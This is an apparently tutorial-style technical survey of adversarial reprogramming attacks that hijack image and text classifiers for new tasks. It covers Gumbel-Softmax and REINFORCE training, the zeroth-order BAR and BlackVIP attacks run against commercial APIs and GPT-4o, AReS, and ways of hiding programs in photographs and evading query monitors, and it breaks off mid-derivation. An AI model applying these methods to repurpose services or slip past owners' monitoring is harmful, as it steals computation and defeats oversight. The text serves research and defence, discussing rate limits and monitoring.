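The method is easiest to understand in two stages. The first puts all the randomness into numbers that don't depend on the program. Each word $n$ in the vocabulary gets a random number $r_n$ from the Gumbel distribution, which can be computed as $-\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The procedure adds $r_n$ to the logarithm of the word's probability $\pi^n$ and chooses the word with the highest total. It selects each word with probability $\pi^n$, so it is equivalent to drawing from $\pi$.

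Choosing the highest total still blocks the gradient. The second stage replaces that choice with a softmax, which gives every word a weight between 0 and 1:

$$g^n = \frac{\exp\left((\log \pi^n + r_n)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log \pi^j + r_j)/\tau\right)}.$$

The constant $\tau$ is the temperature. As it approaches 0, the weight concentrates on the word with the highest total. As it grows, the weights of all the words approach equality.

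Take a vocabulary of three words, and suppose the random numbers come out as 0.1, 1.0 and 0.3.

| Word | Probability $\pi$ | $\log \pi + r$ | Weight at $\tau = 2$ | Weight at $\tau = 0.5$ | Weight at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| who | 0.5 | −0.593 | 0.343 | 0.293 | 0.020 |
| city | 0.3 | −0.204 | 0.417 | 0.637 | 0.980 |
| animal | 0.2 | −1.309 | 0.240 | 0.070 | 0.00002 |

"City" has the highest total, so an actual draw with these random numbers would produce "city", even though "who" is more probable. At temperature 0.1, nearly all the weight is on "city". At temperature 2, the weight is spread fairly evenly across all three words.

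During training, the classifier receives the three embeddings averaged with these weights instead of a single word's embedding. The average changes smoothly with $\pi$, and $\pi$ changes smoothly with $\theta$, so backpropagation can run from the loss to the program. The attacker then minimises the cross-entropy as before. Neekhara and colleagues use no weight penalty in this objective.

An attacker can feed in such an average only on a copy of the model that they run themselves, because a service that takes only text cannot accept an input that is 42% "city" and 34% "who".

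Neekhara and colleagues started every run at a temperature of 2 and lowered it linearly, over 5 epochs for LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time, and over 15 epochs for convolutional networks and bidirectional LSTMs. The final temperature was 0.5 in ten of their fifteen experiments, 0.2 in four and 0.1 in one. Each run lasted 500 epochs, so the temperature stayed at its lowest value for at least 485 of them. They kept the version of each program with the best validation accuracy. These versions had test accuracies between 83.5% and 99.7%, depending on the task and the network.

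### Blends in training, words at test time

Gumbel-Softmax trains the program on blends of words, but the finished program has to send real words, which can differ considerably from the blends. For example, if each embedding were a single number, "who" might be 1, "city" −1 and "animal" 0. With the weights above, the classifier would then receive −0.07 at temperature 2, −0.34 at 0.5 and −0.96 at 0.1, compared with −1 for the real word "city". At temperature 2 the blend is almost the same as "animal", the word with the least weight, and even at 0.5 it is closer to "animal" than to "city".

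A program can therefore learn to produce blends that get the right answer from the classifier but that no sequence of words can reproduce. The loss falls during training, but the program fails when it has to use real words. A tester can catch this by measuring accuracy on the same validation examples twice, once with the blends and once with words drawn from $\pi$. A large gap means that the program depends on the blends. Choosing the final version by validation accuracy also guards against the problem, provided that the validation uses real words.

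The gap narrows as the temperature falls and as the program gives more of the probability to one word. If two words have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and their random numbers are equal, the first gets 91% of the weight at temperature 2 and 99.99% at 0.5. Such uneven probabilities may be why a final temperature of 0.5 was low enough in most of the experiments, although it looks too high in the three-word example.

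It would be simpler to start at 0.1 and stay there, but low temperatures make the gradient noisy. The slope of a word's weight $g$ with respect to its own total is

$$\frac{g(1-g)}{\tau}.$$

If there are only two words and their totals are equal, each has a weight of 0.5, and the slope is 0.125 at temperature 2 and 2.5 at temperature 0.1. If one total is higher by 1, the slope is 0.118 at temperature 2 and less than 0.0005 at temperature 0.1. So at temperature 2 the size of the gradient hardly depends on the random numbers. At 0.1, most draws contribute almost nothing and an occasional near-tie contributes a lot, so the gradient from a small batch may point in a poor direction by chance.

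Lowering the temperature during training is a compromise. A high temperature at the start gives the program a steady gradient while it is still far from a solution, and a low one at the end makes it work with something close to words. If accuracy becomes erratic as the temperature falls, larger batches or a smaller learning rate should help, since both average over more random draws. Neekhara and colleagues trained on only eight texts at a time, with learning rates of 0.005 or 0.01.

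### Turning tokens into pieces of an image

An attacker can reprogram an image classifier to classify text, as Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) do in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*. Because an image classifier takes pixels as input, they do not have to choose words.

Their program is a table that holds a small square image, or patch, for each token of the new task. To turn a text into an image, the attacker looks up the patch for each token and lays the patches out in rows. An image of 384 by 384 pixels fits 24 × 24 = 576 tokens if the patches are 16 pixels wide. Shorter texts can have larger patches, which worked better in early trials. For DNA sequences of 60 letters, the patches were 48 pixels wide.

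The tokens are still discrete, but they are the given input, so no gradient has to reach them. Training adjusts the pixels in the patches, which can change by small amounts. The image procedure from the start of this section therefore works without Gumbel-Softmax, and the classifier receives the same kind of input in training and in use. The method does not work on models that accept only text.

The label mapping assigns ten ImageNet classes to each new class and takes the highest of their ten scores. Taking the average, as Tsai and colleagues did, made training slower. With the maximum, the attacker also doesn't need scores once the program is trained, and can just check which group the predicted class belongs to. To form the groups, the attacker runs the model on a blank image, ranks the ImageNet classes by score, and assigns them to the new classes in turn, so that every new class gets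 some that the model already tends to predict.

Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed four ImageNet classifiers for six tasks. Two tasks are to tell positive reviews from negative ones (of businesses on Yelp and films on IMDB), and two are to sort texts by topic (AG News and DBPedia). The other two use DNA. Splice involves recognising the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out, and H3 involves predicting whether a stretch of DNA wraps around a certain protein.

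The supplement to the conference version, *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), adds a control that removes the target model and trains a single linear layer on the average of the token embeddings. The table compares the control's results with those for EfficientNet-B4, one of the four image classifiers, and for the better of two ordinary text classifiers trained from scratch.

| New task | Reprogrammed EfficientNet-B4 | The same, hidden in a photograph | No target model | Trained from scratch |
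|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.5% | 81.2% | 89.9% | 95.9% |
| IMDB | 87.3% | 81.4% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| AG News | 90.5% | 84.0% | 91.4% | 92.1% |
| DBPedia | 96.8% | 79.5% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| Splice | 92.0% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 93.3% |
| H3 | 80.2% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 86.8% |

On three of the four text tasks, the control without a target model does slightly better than the reprogrammed network. These tasks depend mostly on which words occur, and a table of embeddings can learn this on its own. The 96.8% on DBPedia therefore doesn't show that an image classifier's features are useful for classifying encyclopedia topics.

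The Splice result is much stronger evidence because the order of the letters matters there, averaging the embeddings discards that order, and accuracy without the target model is only 50.4%. A reprogrammed vision transformer, an image classifier that itself divides pictures into patches, reached 95.3% and beat the classifiers trained from scratch. Its margin over the better one was ten of the 490 test sequences, so it is safer to conclude that the two perform about equally well. On H3, the best reprogrammed model reached 82.6%, about four points below training from scratch.

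Running the program takes the attacker very little computation. On an ordinary processor, translating a sequence of 500 tokens took 7.9 milliseconds, while the two text classifiers needed 161.5 and 383.2 milliseconds. The 7.9 milliseconds exclude the image classifier, which runs at the target model owner's expense. Training was also much shorter than in 2018, with at most 100,000 steps of four texts each. On Yelp, which has 560,000 training reviews, that is less than one full pass through the data.

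If the attacker can see the model's scores, the method also works when the new task has more classes than the model's original task. Neekhara and colleagues used only the scores of three ImageNet classes and trained a linear layer to turn them into scores for DBPedia's 14 topics. Accuracy was still 96.3% with the vision transformer but fell to 83.2% with ResNet-50.

In *Cross-Domain Adversarial Reprogramming of a Recurrent Neural Network*, Proca, Banburski and Poggio tried the reverse, reprogramming a text classifier to classify images.

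### Adversarial training and hidden programs

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that adversarial training gave an Inception V3 model almost no protection against being reprogrammed to classify MNIST digits. In this common defence, developers add adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. The reprogrammed model reached 97.52% accuracy with the defence and 97.53% without it, a difference of one digit in a test set of 10,000.

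The program for the defended model was trained for 100,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for the undefended model, and with a weaker weight penalty. So the experiment shows that adversarial training did not prevent reprogramming, but it doesn't rule out that the defence made it harder. It also covers only one network and one easy task.

Even so, there are good reasons to expect the result. Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand small changes to the kind of image it normally sees. An adversarial program can be large, and the digits inside it are unlike the model's training images.

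Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness* that earlier methods for reprogramming image models ignored whether the reprogrammed classifier is itself easy to fool. This matters to people who reprogram a model openly and then rely on its answers.

Elsayed and colleagues also found that a program doesn't have to be conspicuous. They first shrank the frame around the digit to a narrow band. In another experiment, they limited the pattern to a small percentage of the range of pixel values, which made it nearly invisible. Both programs still worked, but with lower accuracy, and the digit in the middle of the image was still plainly visible in both cases.

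To hide the digit as well, they shuffled its pixels over the whole image, which by itself hardly affects accuracy, and added the result faintly to a photograph:

$$P_X = \alpha \tanh\left(\text{shuffle}(\tilde{X}) + W \odot \text{shuffle}(M)\right), \qquad X_{adv} = \text{clip}(X_{photo} + P_X).$$

The shuffle uses the same order every time, the constant $\alpha$ keeps the alteration small, and the clip function limits values to the permitted range. The image looks like an ordinary photograph, but the network returns the label for the digit, although accuracy fell here too.

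The cross-modal experiments indicate how much such hiding reduces accuracy. Neekhara and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to a tenth of the range from black to white and trained for up to twice as many steps. With EfficientNet-B4, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on DBPedia and 12 on Yelp, but by less than one on Splice. The loss evidently depends on the task, so the model's owner cannot count on it to make the attack useless.

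Inspecting single images is therefore a weak defence. But both papers hide all of an attack's inputs in the same photograph, so a model's owner who compared queries might notice thousands of near-copies. Elsayed and colleagues expect that an attacker could make detection harder by using a more complex scheme than shuffling and choosing the photograph more carefully.

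## Training from confidence scores

With score access, an attacker can compute the loss but not its gradient. The attacker can estimate the gradient through zeroth-order optimisation, by sending the same images with slightly different programs and comparing the losses. Tsai and colleagues call their version black-box adversarial reprogramming (BAR). It uses the same program as the white-box image attack, $P = \tanh(W \odot M)$, and differs only in how $W$ is trained.

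### Estimating a gradient from losses

The obvious method is to raise one entry of $W$ at a time and record how the loss changes. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, that takes 268,203 queries per training image to get a single gradient. BAR changes all the entries at once, in a random direction $U_j$, which is a list of random numbers scaled so that its length is 1. If $L(W)$ is the loss and $d$ the number of entries in $W$, one direction gives the estimate

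$$g_j = d \cdot \frac{L(W + \beta U_j) - L(W)}{\beta} \cdot U_j,$$

and the attacker averages $q$ of these:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} g_j.$$

The fraction approximates the slope of the loss in the direction $U_j$. Multiplying it by $U_j$ gives one number for each entry of $W$. Over all possible directions, this product averages to the gradient divided by $d$, so the factor $d$ corrects the scale.

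Suppose $W$ has two entries, the loss is 1.200, and the true gradient, which the attacker can't see, is (2, −1). Moving $W$ by $\beta = 0.01$ in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the loss to 1.204. The slope is therefore 0.4, and the gradient estimate is 2 × 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64), which has the wrong sign in its second entry. Moving $W$ by the same amount in the direction (0.8, −0.6) raises the loss to 1.222, which gives a second estimate of (3.52, −2.64). The two estimates average to (2, −1), the true gradient.

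The estimate is exact here only because there are two entries and the two directions are at right angles. Attacks on real classifiers use far fewer directions than entries. In the autism experiments, a brain image of 200 by 200 pixels left 148,203 trainable entries around it, and $q$, the number of directions, was 25. With a smooth loss, the estimated gradient is then about $\sqrt{148{,}203/25} \approx 77$ times as long as the true one, and nearly all of it is noise. Halving the noise takes four times as many directions. Training can still work because the noise partly cancels over many updates while the small correct part adds up.

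If the step $\beta$ is too large, the loss is no longer close to linear between the two points, and the fraction does not give the slope at $W$. If it is too small, the difference is lost to rounding. Tsai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, which moves a typical entry by only about 0.00002. An ordinary image file stores colour values in 256 levels, 0.0078 apart on the same scale, so most pixels would not change. The paper also describes 0.01 as being of the order of $1/d$, but $1/d$ is about 0.000004, and its pseudo-code omits $\beta$. Anyone who rebuilds the attack should tune $\beta$ on the service itself.

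The rest is ordinary gradient descent with $\bar{g}$ in place of the gradient. Every image in a batch needs one query with the current program and one with each of the $q$ altered programs, so training takes

$$\text{iterations} \times \text{batch size} \times (q + 1)$$

queries. The batch size was 20.

BAR replaces cross-entropy with the focal loss. If $h$ is the confidence in the right answer and $\omega$ is one divided by the number of training examples in that class, the focal loss for one image is

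$$-\omega\,(1-h)^2 \log h.$$

Under cross-entropy, an image with $h = 0.5$ has a loss 6.6 times as large as one with $h = 0.9$. Under the focal loss the ratio is about 164, so training concentrates on the images that the reprogrammed model still gets wrong. The focal loss improved BAR's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points but made little difference to training with gradients.

### Results on medical images

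Tsai and colleagues first ran BAR on ImageNet classifiers that they treated as black boxes, to compare it with gradient training on the same models. They used 25 random directions for the autism task, 55 for diabetic eye disease and 65 for skin cancer.

| New task | Target model | Program trained with gradients | BAR | Target model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, 2 classes | ResNet-50 | 72.99% | 70.33% | 52.88% |
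| Autism | Inception V3 | 72.30% | 70.10% | 52.10% |
| Diabetic eye disease, 5 classes | ResNet-50 | 80.48% | 79.33% | 76.63% |
| Diabetic eye disease | Inception V3 | 76.42% | 74.33% | 74.20% |
| Diabetic eye disease | DenseNet-121 | 75.22% | 72.33% | 71.29% |
| Skin cancer, 7 classes | ResNet-50 | 82.05% | 81.71% | 76.90% |
| Skin cancer | Inception V3 | 82.01% | 80.20% | 68.63% |
| Skin cancer | DenseNet-121 | 80.76% | 78.33% | 68.88% |

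BAR's accuracy is within three percentage points of gradient training's in every case. A useful baseline for these accuracies is the score from always giving the same answer. In the autism dataset, 531 of the 1,034 people had no diagnosis, so always answering "no autism" would be right 51.4% of the time. BAR reaches 70.3%, almost 19 points higher. The best earlier method reached 69.4%, but the dataset is too small to show whether BAR is better.

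The skin-cancer figures are harder to interpret. About 70% of the original images belong to one class. The researchers rebalanced the training images, but it is unclear whether they also rebalanced the 780 test images. If they did, always answering with that class would score about 14%. If they did not, it would score about 70%, and two of the three fine-tuned models would do no better. The researchers do not report class shares for diabetic eye disease.

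Fine-tuning is a weak baseline here. On the autism classification task, after 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, it barely beats always predicting the same class. Better settings might have narrowed the gap between fine-tuning and reprogramming.

### What the commercial runs show

The paid runs used services from two companies. Clarifai offered one model that sorts images into "safe" and four kinds of objectionable content, and another that only tells whether an image is suitable for work. Microsoft's Custom Vision trains a model on whatever labelled images a customer uploads. Tsai and colleagues uploaded traffic signs and then reprogrammed the resulting model, whose design they did not know. (A customer who wanted an autism classifier from that service could have uploaded the brain images directly.)

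| Target model, reprogrammed for autism | $q$ | Queries | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, suitable for work or not | 15 | 12,800 | 64.04% | $14.24 |
| Clarifai, suitable for work or not | 25 | 24,000 | 65.70% | $23.20 |
| Clarifai, content moderation | 15 | 11,900 | 65.14% | $13.52 |
| Clarifai, content moderation | 25 | 23,800 | 67.32% | $23.04 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 1 | 1,860 | 48.15% | $3.72 |
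| Microsoft, traffic signs | 5 | 5,580 | 62.34% | $11.16 |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 10 | 10,230 | 67.80% | $20.46 |

The best runs cost $23.04 and $20.46, so the paper's total of "less than $24" applies to each company's service separately.

The Microsoft query counts match a single pass through the 930 training images in each run, since 930 × (1 + 1) = 1,860, 930 × (5 + 1) = 5,580 and 930 × (10 + 1) = 10,230. At 20 images per batch, one pass gives 47 updates of the program, so even the longest run tried only about 470 random directions. The Clarifai counts don't fit the same formula, because one pass at $q = 15$ should take 14,880 queries, more than either model received.

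With one direction per update, accuracy stayed below the 51.4% that always giving the same answer would score. With ten directions, it was well above that level, at 69.15% according to the paper's text and 67.80% according to its table. The difference is between one and two of the 104 test images, so it hardly affects the conclusion, but it helps to specify which figure is being quoted.

A content moderation classifier was also reprogrammed to detect diabetic eye disease, with 72.75% accuracy at a cost of $31.68. Without knowing the share of examples in each class, we can't tell how accurate it would be to always predict the most common class.

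### BlackVIP: two-sided steps and a program for each image

*BlackVIP* (2023) changes both the estimator and the program. Its estimator, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, takes two opposite steps from the current parameters $\phi$:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{L(\phi + c\Delta) - L(\phi - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is a list of random numbers, for example +1s and −1s, and $c$ is the step size. The estimate takes two queries per image, however many parameters there are. Stepping in both directions removes the error caused by the loss's curvature. For example, if the loss is $w^2$ and $w$ is 1, the true slope is 2. A one-sided step of 0.1 gives (1.21 − 1)/0.1 = 2.1, while the two-sided version gives (1.21 − 0.81)/0.2 = 2.

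Two-sided steps do nothing about the larger source of noise. All the parameters move together, so the estimate for each one includes the effects of all the others with random signs. BlackVIP reduces this noise with a "gradient correction", a form of momentum. With $m_t$ for the previous change and a constant $\mu$ between 0 and 1, the update is

$$m_{t+1} = \mu m_t - a_t\,\hat{g}(\phi_t + \mu m_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + m_{t+1},$$

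where $a_t$ is the step size. Each change keeps part of the previous one, so a single bad estimate can't turn the training around. The attacker also measures the gradient at the point to which momentum is about to carry the parameters, and can correct the course if the loss is rising there. According to *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (2024), a follow-up, this steadies a path that noisy estimates would otherwise make erratic. In the original paper, the benefit for this estimator is a conjecture.

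A small network called the Coordinator generates the program. Its frozen encoder, pretrained on images, summarises the input, and a small trainable decoder turns the summary into a pattern, so each image gets its own program. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the Coordinator had about 9,000 trainable parameters to estimate, compared with 37,000 for BAR's pattern.

The Coordinator defeats the purpose of stealing computation, because the attacker has to run its encoder on every image before sending a query. In the CLIP experiments described next, that encoder was a vision transformer of the same type as the target model's image encoder.

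### Ten datasets, with and without gradients

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the two attacks on ten tasks, including recognising flowers, food, cars, traffic signs, house numbers and types of land in satellite photographs. One target model was CLIP, which can sort images into new classes without any program, given only the class names. With CLIP, the attacker had 16 training images per class. The other target was a standard vision transformer with a fixed list of classes, for which the attacker had the full training sets.

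| Method | CLIP, average accuracy | Queries | Standard model, average accuracy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 57.2% | 0.12 million | – | – |
| BAR | 61.4% | 613 million | 20.4% | 1,724 million |
| BlackVIP | 62.9% | 754 million | 34.8% | 2,586 million |
| Program trained with gradients | 74.4% | 17 million | 56.8% | 43 million |

The modest gains on CLIP come almost entirely from two tasks. BAR raises accuracy from 47.9% to 77.3% on satellite photographs and from 17.9% to 34.6% on house numbers, while BlackVIP reaches 73.3% and 44.4%, respectively. On the other eight tasks, CLIP averages 63.2% with no program, 62.7% with BAR and 63.9% with BlackVIP. Gradient training reaches 74.1% on those eight, so BAR and BlackVIP missed most of the possible improvement despite several hundred million queries.

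The shortfall is much larger on the standard model. BlackVIP reached 34.8% with a vision transformer as its encoder and 30.8% with a ResNet-50. The comparison doesn't include an untrained program, so it shows how far both attacks fall short of gradient training but not how much they improved on an untrained program.

This is hard to reconcile with the medical results, where BAR nearly matched gradient training. The number of classes, up to 397 here, explains only part of the difference, because BAR also reached just 43.1% on the ten classes of satellite photographs, compared with 96.7% for gradient training. Tuning may also matter, since Tsai and colleagues chose the number of random directions separately for each task, whereas Zhang and colleagues, who were testing BAR against their own method, took its settings from the BlackVIP project. BAR's medical results may therefore not predict how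 well it will do on a new task.

### Why GPT-4o hardly responded

Zhang and colleagues also tried both attacks on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts text and images, using the satellite task. It scored 59.4% with no program, 59.1% with BAR and 60.1% with BlackVIP. They conclude that such a model is robust enough to ignore the patterns. When they showed it an image of a flower with a pattern added, GPT-4o mentioned the alteration in its written reasoning and still identified the flower correctly.

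One of two other possible explanations is that the attacks on GPT-4o used too few queries. The reported costs imply a price of $1.80 per thousand queries, and so about 32,000 training queries for BAR and 48,000 for BlackVIP, or 200 and 300 for each of the 160 training images. In the experiments with CLIP, BAR used an average of about 36,700 queries per training image and BlackVIP about 45,100, more than a hundred times as many.

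The scores could also explain the failure. GPT-4o does not return class probabilities by default, so the researchers asked it to write a confidence between 0 and 1 for each class. If a model writes 0.8 before and after a small change to the image, the estimated slope is zero and the attack would fail, even if the model's internal scores had changed.

Results on LLaVA, an open model that also takes text and images, give the robustness explanation more support. The attacks made roughly one million and ten million queries, yet accuracy still fell from 40.1% to 34.1% with BAR and 39.4% with BlackVIP. However, these models also generated their scores as text, so the experiment does not show whether the attacks failed to raise accuracy because the models were insensitive or because the scores were coarse.

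Zeroth-order training can fail in the same way on a related problem, adapting a classifier to degraded photographs without labels. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested three zeroth-order methods of training patterns for this task. On low-contrast images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.6% to 4.1%, 26.8% and 12.7%. Without labels, the training could only reward confidence, and it found patterns that made the model confidently wrong. This collapse is less likely in reprogramming, where labels are available. The paper also tested a possible shortcut, computing the gradient on a local model and using it for the remote one, but the gradients of different architectures had a similarity of only about 0.0006, where 1 would mean the same direction.

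### Querying once and reprogramming a local model

Zhang and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by moving the training to the attacker's own computer. Their method, AReS, needs a publicly available image encoder.

1. Send each training image to the service once, without a program, and store the probabilities it returns.
2. Add one linear layer to the local encoder and train only that layer, so that the local model's probabilities $p_L$ match the service's $p_S$. The loss for one image is $-\sum_j p_{S,j}\log p_{L,j}$, a sum over the service's classes. They call this step priming.
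3. Train a program for the local model by ordinary gradient descent, using the labels of the new task.
4. Classify new images with the program and the local model. The service plays no further part.

If the service has a fixed list of classes, the local model learns to give each flower picture the same mixture of ImageNet labels that the service gives it. A Bayesian-guided label mapping then converts these labels to flower classes.

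For the ten tasks with CLIP, AReS made about 17,000 queries and took 3.7 hours to train, compared with 186 hours for BAR and 198 for BlackVIP. Its average accuracy was 65.4%. With the standard model as the service, it reached 50.4%. On the satellite task, AReS reached 87.2% with GPT-4o for $0.30. With a Clarifai model, it reached 83.2% for $0.20, while BlackVIP reached 72.1% for $67.30.

Much of this accuracy comes from the local model. An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, gives these results for the satellite task with CLIP as the service:

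| What the attacker uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP with no program | 47.9% |
| Local model after priming, with no program | 45.6% |
| Local model with a trained program, no priming | 70.6% |
| Local model with a trained output layer, no priming | 73.8% |
| Local model with both, no priming | 80.1% |
| AReS | 85.7% |

Zhang and colleagues compare AReS with the local program alone and attribute a 15.1-point gain to priming. But AReS also has a trained layer, so it is fairer to compare it with the local model that has both a program and a layer. By that comparison, the service adds 5.6 points. An attacker who never contacted the service would still have beaten BAR and BlackVIP on this task.

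The standard model shows the same pattern. Reprogramming the local vision transformer alone gave an average of 45.3% over the ten tasks, more than BlackVIP achieved with the larger model behind the service. Priming added 5.1 points.

AReS fails where the local encoder is too weak for the task. CLIP with no program scores 85.9% on food and 65.2% on cars, while AReS scores 68.8% and 43.2%. Programs don't help much on these tasks, since even gradient training on CLIP itself gives 81.6% on food and 66.2% on cars. Zhang and colleagues suggest a variant that checks the primed local model first and goes back to querying CLIP if it seems too weak. This variant averages 69.3%, but on such tasks it must pay to query CLIP for every image it classifies.

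### Whether the service has been reprogrammed or copied

Reprogramming, as Elsayed and colleagues defined it, runs every new input through the target model. AReS sends no inputs to the service after training, because the attacker has partly copied the service and reprogrammed the copy. Success with AReS is therefore not evidence that a service can be reprogrammed, and the 87.2% result is not evidence that anyone reprogrammed GPT-4o.

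Zhang and colleagues distinguish priming from distillation, the usual name for training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is meant to produce a finished model for the same classes, while priming only prepares the local model and can use classes unrelated to the new task. This is a fair distinction between training procedures, but it doesn't change which model is used afterwards.

How much AReS learns from the service varies widely. On food, it reaches 68.8%, while reprogramming the local model without priming gives 18.0%, so most of its accuracy depends on the service's answers. AReS gained little from a service with specialist knowledge. When the service was a model trained on skin images and the attacker had a general encoder, accuracy on skin lesions rose only from 62.5% to 63.6%. On ImageNet, AReS scored 80.1%, compared with 67.4% for a program trained on CLIP with gradients,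 but its local encoder had probably learned that task already, since Zhang and colleagues describe it elsewhere as pretrained on ImageNet.

They also prove that the reprogrammed local model's expected loss exceeds that of the reprogrammed service by at most $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the two models' raw scores differ by at most $\epsilon$ on average, even when each model has its own best program. The result depends almost entirely on this assumption. Priming is meant to satisfy it by matching the models' answers on unaltered images, but nothing in the procedure keeps the two models close once the local program is added.

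An attacker who copies the classifier instead of reprogramming it has to run the copy themselves and gets no free computation from the service. The owner then has to worry about a few thousand ordinary-looking queries rather than millions of strange ones.

### Reading the scores without training a program

*You Only Reprogram Once* (September 2026) uses a one-pass label mapping that also takes one query per training image but keeps using the target model. The mapping is a readout of the model's scores and needs no gradients, so it also works with score access.

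Let $z$ be the list of scores for one image. For each new class $c$, the attacker records the average list $\mu_c$ and the class's share $\pi_c$ of the training images. One table $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, holds how the scores vary and how they rise and fall together among images of the same class. A new image goes to the class with the highest value of

$$z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c.$$

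This is linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to scores that separate the classes reliably. Suppose two classes differ by 2 in one score, which has a variance of 4 within each class, and by 1 in another, unrelated score, which has a variance of 0.25. The first score gets a weight of 2/4 = 0.5 and the second gets 1/0.25 = 4, so the second counts eight times as much even though the classes differ less in it.

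With 1,000 scores, $\Sigma$ has 500,500 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred images. The method therefore blends $\Sigma$ with a simpler table in which all the scores vary equally and independently. The proportions are those that give the highest accuracy on validation images, which also need one query each.

On 102 kinds of flowers, with 16 training images per class, the one-pass method reached 94.0% with a small version of CLIP after 17 seconds of training. BAR and BlackVIP reached 71.0% and 70.6% with a stronger version. The comparison is loose because the one-pass method also used several written descriptions for each class, but it took far less effort to train. It was again weak on house numbers, scoring 56.5% with the large network trained on Instagram photographs, while a program and output layer trained with gradients scored 85.7%.

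These experiments used public networks and their raw scores. If a service returns probabilities instead, taking their logarithms recovers the raw scores up to a constant for each image. Rounding is a greater obstacle because a service that reports three decimals rounds most of 1,000 class probabilities to zero.

Fitting the label mapping before training a program makes even more sense with score access than with gradients, because fitting the mapping requires only one query per image. The additional queries needed to train a program with zeroth-order optimization are justified only if the program improves on the mapping alone.

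### Prices, rate limits and monitoring

In the runs described above, a thousand queries cost about $1 to $2. At Clarifai's $1.20, BAR's 613 million queries for the ten CLIP tasks would have cost about $735,000. Attacks on paid services therefore have to stop training early, as the single-pass runs on Microsoft's service did. The attacker keeps paying after training, because every image classified is another query. An attacker who pays the normal price is buying the computation, so reprogramming can be theft in the strict sense only if the service is free or charges a flat fee.

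A rate limit would mainly hinder attacks that need many queries. At ten queries a second, the best Microsoft run would take 17 minutes, the CLIP runs would take nearly two years, and AReS would take less than half an hour for all ten tasks.

The training queries of BAR and BlackVIP contain repetition that a monitor could look for. In a single pass with $q = 25$, BAR sends each training image 26 times with almost the same pattern around it, and BlackVIP sends images in pairs with opposite changes. AReS and the one-pass readout send each image only once during training, so their queries lack this repetition. These are inferences from how the methods work, since neither Tsai and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a rate limit or a monitor against their attacks.

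An owner can also return less information. Zhang and colleagues tested this on AReS with the satellite task. Accuracy fell from 85.7% with all ten scores to 80.1% when the service gave only the top class and its score, and to 70.7% when it gave only the top class. The local model with a trained program had reached 70.6% without any queries, so the labels added practically nothing. Labels alone also don't show the small changes in score that BAR and BlackVIP need. An attacker who wants the service itself to perform the new task needs a training method that works with only labels.

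## Training from predicted labels with REINFORCE

The label-only attack of Neekhara and colleagues uses only the class that the target model predicts. It cannot use Gumbel-Softmax, which needs the model's parameters to backpropagate gradients through the classifier. Neekhara and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which tries actions and makes the successful ones more likely.

The 2018 version of their paper contains this attack, and the abstract of the 2019 conference version mentions both white-box and black-box settings. In 2020, Tsai and colleagues presented BAR as the first method to extend transfer learning to black-box models. They described the text work as white-box only, which both versions of the paper show is wrong. BAR needs more information from each query than the text attack does but, unlike the text attack, it works on images.

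### The program as a policy

Reinforcement learning describes a problem in terms of states, actions, a policy and a reward. Here the state is a text $t$ from the new task, such as a surname. The action is the whole sequence of words $s$ that the attacker sends to the classifier. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, and that is the adversarial program itself, the table $\theta$ that gives a probability for every word at every position. The reward depends only on whether the label mapping turns the classifier's answer into the right label:

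$$r(t,s) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } h_g(f(s)) = y_t \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

As before, $f$ is the target model and $h_g$ is the label mapping. The correct label for $t$ is $y_t$. The attacker knows $y_t$ for the training texts, so they can compute a reward from only the class label that $f$ predicts.

Each attempt consists of one action, in which the program generates a complete sequence for the classifier to label. The next text does not depend on the last, unlike in a game such as chess, where an action changes the state and the reward may come many moves later. The only delay here is within the sequence, because all its words share a single reward.

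Training maximises the expected reward, $J(\theta)$, which is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ if the reprogrammed classifier is right with probability $p$. A program that guesses at random among five languages has an expected reward of −0.6, and one that is right 80% of the time has 0.6. Maximising the expected reward therefore directly maximises accuracy on the training texts, whereas cross-entropy is used as a substitute for accuracy because it has a useful gradient.

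One step of training goes as follows.

1. Take a small batch of labelled texts from the new task.
2. For each text, compute the word probabilities at every position and draw one word from each.
3. Send the resulting sequences to the classifier, translate its answers with the label mapping, and give each sequence +1 or −1.
4. Work out how to change $\theta$ to make each sequence more likely, multiply that change by the sequence's reward, and average over the batch.
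5. Change $\theta$ by a small amount in the resulting direction.

The classifier takes part only in step 3. Everything else happens on the attacker's computer.

### Deriving the gradient

Step 4 comes from REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992. Write $\pi(s \mid t;\theta)$ for the probability that the program turns text $t$ into sequence $s$. The expected reward for one text is a sum over all possible sequences:

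$$J(\theta) = \sum_s \pi(s \mid t;\theta)\, r(t,s).$$

The target model never changes, so the reward for a given sequence doesn't depend on $\theta$. Only the probabilities do, and the gradient is

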